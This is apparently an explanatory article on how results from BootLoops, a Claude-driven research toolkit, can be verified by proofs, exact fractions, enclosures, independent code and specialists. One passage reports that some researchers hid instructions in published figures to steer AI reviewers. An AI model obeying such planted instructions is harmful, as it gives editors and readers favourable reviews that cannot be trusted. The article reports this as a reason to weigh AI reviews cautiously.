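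A specialist may have helped with a paper without being a co-author. The overview paper thanks 23 people for "advice and collaboration", but it does not say which subjects they helped with. Grimm, who studies flux vacua, is on that list, but he co-authored the paper on the Watson integral and not the one on vacua. Someone who gave advice may have answered a single question and never seen the final draft. A co-author normally approves the whole paper but may be able to vouch for only part of it. Edwards and Lewis, for example, can judge whether a model of DNA makes sense without having checked every line of the code that evaluates it.

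The lack of a specialist's signature is a particular concern for Medicare and ozone, where the right calculation depends on detailed official rules. Someone who works with the star ratings would know at once whether a cut point that differs from the exact minimum was a problem or the intended effect of another rule, such as the guardrail. Clinical trial calculations also require specialist knowledge, since an exact error rate is useful only if the design and the assumed response rates are realistic.

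### Training the next experts

The approach depends on people like O'Dwyer and Desai, who became experts before language models could do much of the work. Schwartz now gives Claude assignments he might once have given to a graduate student. Zinner quotes him as writing, "I still don't know how to train graduate students". He has felt this way since the December experiment, and increasingly so.

Critics worry that students who hand tasks over to AI will not acquire the judgement that comes from doing them. *Anthropic reinvents the hamster wheel* (2026), a scientist's criticism of automated research tools, argues that such tools remove the struggles through which scientists come to understand the systems they study. Minas Karamanis argued similarly, in an essay about astrophysics that many researchers shared, that the main product of a student's project is the scientist it trains. In response,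 Boxo Barks' *The machines are not, in fact, fine* (2026) raises the suspicion that Claude helped write the essay, though that would not make its argument wrong.

Early-career scientific tasks are among the easiest to hand over to AI. In The Infinitesimal's *Thoughts on AI in academia*, a geneticist describes giving Codex and Claude nine short projects meant for new doctoral students, rewritten as prompts, and concludes that the models can now mimic work at that level. Schwartz's twenty-minute test was similar. Zinner points out that the weeks Schwartz spent on the original program may still have taught him something about the calculation, even though he did not find the better algorithm that Claude did.

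Statistics on AI and scientific careers are mixed. Zinner describes a *Nature* analysis of 41 million papers in six natural sciences. Papers that used AI averaged about two junior authors instead of nearly three, but junior scientists who adopted AI became project leaders about 1.4 years sooner. Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science*, whose title sums up the *Nature* paper's message, notes that the paper counts many kinds of machine learning as AI. Most of the data come from before generative AI. The study measured who signed papers and who led projects, so it can't show whether the faster-promoted scientists had learned as much as their peers.

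Supervising a model can teach skills too. Schwartz learned to tell whether a run was making progress by watching many of them. But he had decades of experience in physics, and a beginner might not learn the same thing from the same output. In December, he caught the wrong factorization formula because he could have done the calculation himself. A student would probably need to have done some similar calculations to learn to catch such a mistake.

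The argument is weaker for the judgement O'Dwyer showed. Knowing that ecologists would be unimpressed comes from reading, conferences and arguments with colleagues as much as from writing code. A student who spends less time programming could spend more on these. Supervisors could also keep some of the practice by having students work through a small case, such as the forest with two trees, before Claude calculates the full census. Nobody knows whether that would be enough for students to develop judgement like O'Dwyer's, and it would take years to find out.

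## Judging whether a BootLoops result can be trusted

A specialist can tell whether a BootLoops result matters, but anyone who wants to use it also needs to know whether it is correct. After his December experiment, Schwartz concluded that expertise in the subject was essential for judging Claude's accuracy. Readers with less expertise can still learn a good deal about a single result by asking four questions:

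1. Is the support a proof, an exact fraction, a range that must contain the answer, or agreement between numbers?
2. Did the programs calculate the quantity that the question called for?
3. Do the data and the model suit the question?
4. Has anyone outside the project repeated the calculation?

### What each kind of support can miss

| Support | Example | What it establishes | What can still be wrong |
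|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | No product of two complete elliptic integrals equals the general Watson integral | The statement holds in every case it covers | A bug in the program that carried out the proof, or a summary that goes further than the theorem |
| Exact fraction | The evidence for an evolutionary tree | The answer has no rounding or sampling error | The polynomials or the counts that went into the calculation |
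| Enclosure (a range proven to contain the answer) | A term of Muller's recurrence | The true value lies in the range | The formula, or a range too wide to decide anything |
| Numerical agreement | The thirty Feynman integrals | Two calculations match at the points tested | An error that both calculations share |

A proof supports only the exact statement it proves. Torres mentions an example from outside BootLoops, an OpenAI preprint about matrix multiplication. The theorem in the text did not match the version written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. It is easy to make a similar mistake with the Watson theorem by falsely summarizing it as "the Watson integral has no closed form".

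Claims that something does not exist need particular care, because some rest on a theorem and others on a search that found nothing. For example, a failed search for an expression for a constant in terms of known ones rules out only relations with small coefficients. Schwartz observes this distinction when he writes that the period of a generic elliptic curve "is not expected" to be a combination of classical constants, which is a weaker claim than saying it isn't one.

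### Checking that it is the right quantity

An exact calculation can answer a slightly different question from the one the user asked. Suppose Claude compares a fair coin with a biased one after eight heads in ten tosses. It calculates the probability of the exact sequence for the fair coin, which is 1/1024, but the probability of eight heads in any order for the biased coin. There are 45 possible orders, so the second probability is 45/495, or 1/11. Both fractions are correct and would pass every BootLoops check on exact fractions, but they are probabilities of different events. Their ratio is about 93, while the true Bayes factor is about 2.1.

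Running the programs again would give 93 again. Checking that the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 1 would not help, because they do so whether each of the 1,024 sequences has probability 1/1024 or each of the eleven possible counts has probability 1/11.

A rough bound shows the mistake. The bias that fits these tosses best makes them only 6.9 times as probable as a fair coin does. The evidence averages the tosses' probability over all biases, so the Bayes factor can't be larger than 6.9.

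Many results can be roughly checked in this way. In the bubble integral at *s* = 2, for example, the denominator is never above 1, so the integral must be at least 1. A physicist can also evaluate an integral with a general numerical program and compare the first three or four digits with those from the BootLoops formula. The integral's definition should come from the original question, because copying it from Claude's files would also copy any mistake in them.

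### Checking the data and the model

Exact arithmetic does not reduce errors in the data. In the one-site example with four species, the Bayes factor of 31/11 favoured the tree that pairs humans with chimpanzees. If someone had accidentally swapped the chimpanzee and gorilla rows, the same factor of 31/11 would have favoured pairing humans with gorillas.

A biologist can sometimes tell that a model is unsuitable without calculating any evidence. The Jukes–Cantor model treats the four DNA bases alike, so it predicts that each makes up about a quarter of every sequence. If G and C together make up 60 percent of an alignment, the model does not describe those species well. The biologist could then ask for enclosures under a model that allows unequal base frequencies. If the enclosures for two trees overlap, the exact fractions from the simpler model are not a good reason to prefer one of them.

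### Gatekeeper, Trust and the check on the diagram

BootLoops runs some checks automatically. Gatekeeper and Trust record the precision and origin of reference values, and they check the output of reductions using code separate from the reduction programs. Seedling checks that a family of integrals matches its diagram before any reduction starts. Schwartz's overview paper lists these tasks in one row of a table and does not explain how the programs perform them, but small examples show why they are useful.

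An integral that equals π²/12 − (ln 2)²/2 might be stored in a file to forty digits, with only the first twenty correct. Twelve times the integral, minus π², plus six times (ln 2)² should be zero, but the stored value gives a result that differs from zero by about 10<sup>−19</sup>. A program that is set to require forty correct digits will reject this true relation and may then report that no relation with small coefficients exists. If the file recorded a precision of twenty digits, the program could avoid this false conclusion.

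A simple independent check of a reduction is to calculate one of the integrals directly. The rule for the bubble with its denominator squared is *B*<sub>2</sub> = 2(*B* + 1)/(4 − *s*), which gives 2.57 at *s* = 2. A program with a minus sign in place of the plus would give 0.57, and direct integration would show that this is wrong.

Another BootLoops program, Winnow, supplies a proof with every identity it produces. Such a proof can be very short. For the bubble, it is enough to write down the function

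(2*x* − 1)/(1 − *s* *x*(1 − *x*)).

Its derivative with respect to *x* is

(4 − *s*)/(1 − *s* *x*(1 − *x*))² − 2/(1 − *s* *x*(1 − *x*)).

The function equals −1 at *x* = 0 and 1 at *x* = 1, so the integral of its derivative is 2. Therefore (4 − *s*)*B*<sub>2</sub> − 2*B* = 2, which is the rule above in another form. A reader can confirm this with ordinary calculus, without knowing how a program found the function.

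The check on the diagram is possible because the diagram alone determines the polynomials in the integral. The bubble has two lines. Call their variables *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> and their masses *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub>. Cutting either line removes the loop but leaves the diagram in one piece, which gives the polynomial *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>. Cutting both separates it into two pieces, which gives the term −*s* *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>. With the masses included, the second polynomial is

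−*s* *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + (*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>)(*m*<sub>1</sub>² *x*<sub>1</sub> + *m*<sub>2</sub>² *x*<sub>2</sub>).

If both masses are 1, and *x*<sub>1</sub> = *x* and *x*<sub>2</sub> = 1 − *x*, this becomes the familiar 1 − *s* *x*(1 − *x*). If someone enters the second line as massless, the result is *x* − *s* *x*(1 − *x*) instead. A program that compares the two expressions can stop the calculation before it runs for hours on the wrong family.

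If the user needed a massive particle and Claude drew a massless one, the integral and the diagram would still match. AI also wrote Gatekeeper, Trust and Seedling, so these programs can contain bugs.

### What anyone can rerun without a language model

The BootLoops programs do not need a language model to run, so a reader can repeat most of a calculation without Claude:

- **Feynman integrals.** A physicist can run the evaluation program that comes with each formula and get comparison values from pySecDec or FIESTA.
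- **Exact fractions.** Any programming language that handles whole numbers of unlimited size can repeat the sum.
- **Complete lists.** Adding up the weights again and looking for duplicates is much easier than making the list.
- **Enclosures.** Baller uses the public library Arb, so a programmer can enter the same formula in Arb directly.
- **Audits.** Schwartz distributes Recount together with the audits.
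- **The Watson integral.** Differentiation will be enough to confirm the equation once its certificate is public.

Running the same program again mainly guards against copying mistakes and altered files, because a bug will usually produce the same wrong answer each time. To find a bug, someone has to write new code from the definition of the problem. For the fifteen Feynman integrals that other physicists had already calculated, Schwartz states in a companion paper what each calculation took from the literature, which helps a reader judge how independent the calculation was.

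Claude's own part is harder to repeat. In a second run, it might choose different functions or give up earlier. This hardly matters for a closed form, which Schwartz describes as hard to produce and easy to check. It matters more when the user needs to know what else Claude tried. If Claude tested twenty ways of dividing a text between two authors and the paper reported only the best one, a reader who reran that calculation would learn nothing about the other nineteen, but could find them in a log of every attempt.

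### Does any result rest on Claude's judgement?

Schwartz's claim that no result rests on the model's judgment is true of the arithmetic, but Claude can still make mistakes when it writes programs, chooses methods and helps describe the results.

Errors in code can survive testing. For example, some programs for the complete elliptic integral *K* take *k* as input, and others take *k*². Both give π/2 at *k* = 0, so a test at that point can't reveal a mix-up between the two. At *k* = 0.5 the correct value is about 1.686, but a program that treats 0.5 as *k*² returns about 1.854. If Claude chooses the test cases for its own routine, the misunderstanding that caused an error may also lead it to choose a test that doesn't reveal the error.

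A Feynman formula with the wrong convention would almost certainly fail the thirty-digit comparison. With the same mistake in a ball arithmetic calculation, the program would return a narrow, valid range around the wrong number.

Correct code can still give a wrong result if the problem is set up incorrectly, as in the mismatch between a sequence of tosses and a count of heads. A correct result can also be described badly. The overview paper's unexplained use of Siegel's formula for string flux vacua may be an example, since a reader can't tell whether the gap is in the method or only in the explanation.

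The toolkit's safeguards, such as planted controls and repeated calculations with different primes, work best against errors that affect one calculation and not another. They are less effective when both calculations rest on the same misunderstanding. Two programs that share no code may still both have been written by Claude, so programs by other people are especially valuable checks.

A second language model can also help by reviewing the work. In the December experiment, GPT caught some of Claude's errors. Torres describes a protein design competition in which one team had a separate agent review its work. The reviewer improved the work but could not guarantee that it was correct, because the agents shared assumptions. Torres also reports that some researchers have hidden instructions in published figures to steer AI reviewers, so a favourable AI review of someone else's paper is weak evidence.

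Language models are even less reliable at judging whether a result is worth having. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) describes a study in which researchers used language models to generate ideas from recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, then invited the preprints' authors to rate them. In all, 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings, covering each idea's novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and whether they would favour adopting it. Automated evaluators, including leading language models, agreed only weakly with the experts. Giving the models extra literature or asking them to act as a scientist helped very little.

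A smaller model trained on the human ratings did up to 27 percent better than the leading models and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers. This suggests that models can learn some of this judgement from specialists. The ratings concerned ideas rather than calculations, so they are weak evidence of whether a model can find a wrong sign, but they support Schwartz's decision to take Claude's apparent breakthroughs to people like O'Dwyer and Desai.

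### How SolutionsX checks an agent's work

*SolutionsX* (Dimitrov, 2026) describes a toolkit for another part of physics whose agents also rely on a program to check their work. Vasil Dimitrov, a physicist at the Bulgarian Academy of Sciences, built it mainly for supergravity, a group of theories that combine gravity with a proposed symmetry between two basic kinds of particle. A solution in this field is a set of formulas for the shape of spacetime and the fields in it. Published solutions are hard to check because papers contain typing errors and do not always state their conventions, so a careful reader may have to derive the whole solution again.

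SolutionsX stores theories and solutions as code. The record of a theory contains its equations without coordinates. The record of a solution adds coordinates and explicit formulas, along with the calculations that verify them. Anyone with Mathematica can replay a record in a fresh session. This matters because a calculation in a long session may depend on a definition that someone typed hours earlier and never saved.

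Like BootLoops, the package contains no AI. A separate agent uses it to check each claim before making the claim. In three blind test runs, an agent reworked published physics problems, and Dimitrov reports that it correctly turned a recent paper into code in under three hours.

A proposed solution to known equations is easier to check than a formula for an unknown integral. A program can put the solution into the equations and see whether they hold, just as putting √2 into *x*² = 2 shows that √2 is a solution. If they hold exactly, there is no need to compare digits. BootLoops can do something similar with a differential equation, but the final evidence for most of its Feynman formulas is numerical.

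Replaying a record can't show that an agent stored the right theory, but connections between records offer some protection against storing the wrong one. In one of Dimitrov's examples, one black hole solution is a limit of another, so a mistake in either could create a mismatch between them.

BootLoops has the advantage of not requiring Mathematica. But Schwartz's overview paper does not describe a replayable record that keeps each result's original question, input data, code and checks together. Such a record would save an outside reader a lot of work, particularly in the statistical projects and audits, where the data and the rules matter as much as the arithmetic.

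### Verification so far

In October 2026, Zinner reported that work to explore and verify the project's 36 manuscripts was continuing. The overview paper gives results for only two of its subjects, the thirty Feynman integrals and the Watson integral. For the others, Schwartz refers readers to companion papers on the project's website and lists no journal for any of them.

Two of the methods that the Feynman bootstrap combines had already passed peer review. In 2025, *Physical Review D* published the method that uses an integral's singular points, and in 2026 the *Journal of High Energy Physics* published the fitting method. This is a reason to take the approach seriously, but the referees did not assess the new integrals.

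As of early December 2026, no journal appears to have accepted any of the companion papers, and no outside group appears to have published a replication, a correction or its own research using the toolkit. Two months is a short time for any of these, so the lack of replications is not evidence against the results. It is also unclear how many specialists have looked at the results, so the lack of corrections does not support them. The biologists, mathematicians and others who signed companion papers bring outside expertise, but as co-authors they are not independent reviewers.

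Outside readers also need to check claims that a result is new, because no program can prove that a literature search missed nothing. Dimitrov points to a collection of nearly a thousand problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. By mid-2026, AI had contributed to more than a hundred of them, but many of these contributions turned out to be rediscoveries of obscure published results. A result that Claude rediscovered would still be correct, but it would be weaker evidence of what the toolkit can add.

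The number of manuscripts slows outside checking, since few people could assess work in 18 fields. According to Torres, AI systems now produce scientific work faster than researchers can check and understand it. Even a result that a computer has fully verified can take people a lot of work to understand. For example, mathematicians have started a joint project to extract a readable proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers, from a computer-checked version that nobody yet understands.

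An outside specialist can check a result quickly if they already have the tools and a reason to use them. Lance Dixon had both when he verified Claude's nine-loop amplitude. For most BootLoops results, someone would first have to learn the problem and write new code. The known integrals are the easiest to start with because physicists can compare them with formulas they already trust. The health and ozone audits probably need the most preparation because the official rules they involve are detailed.
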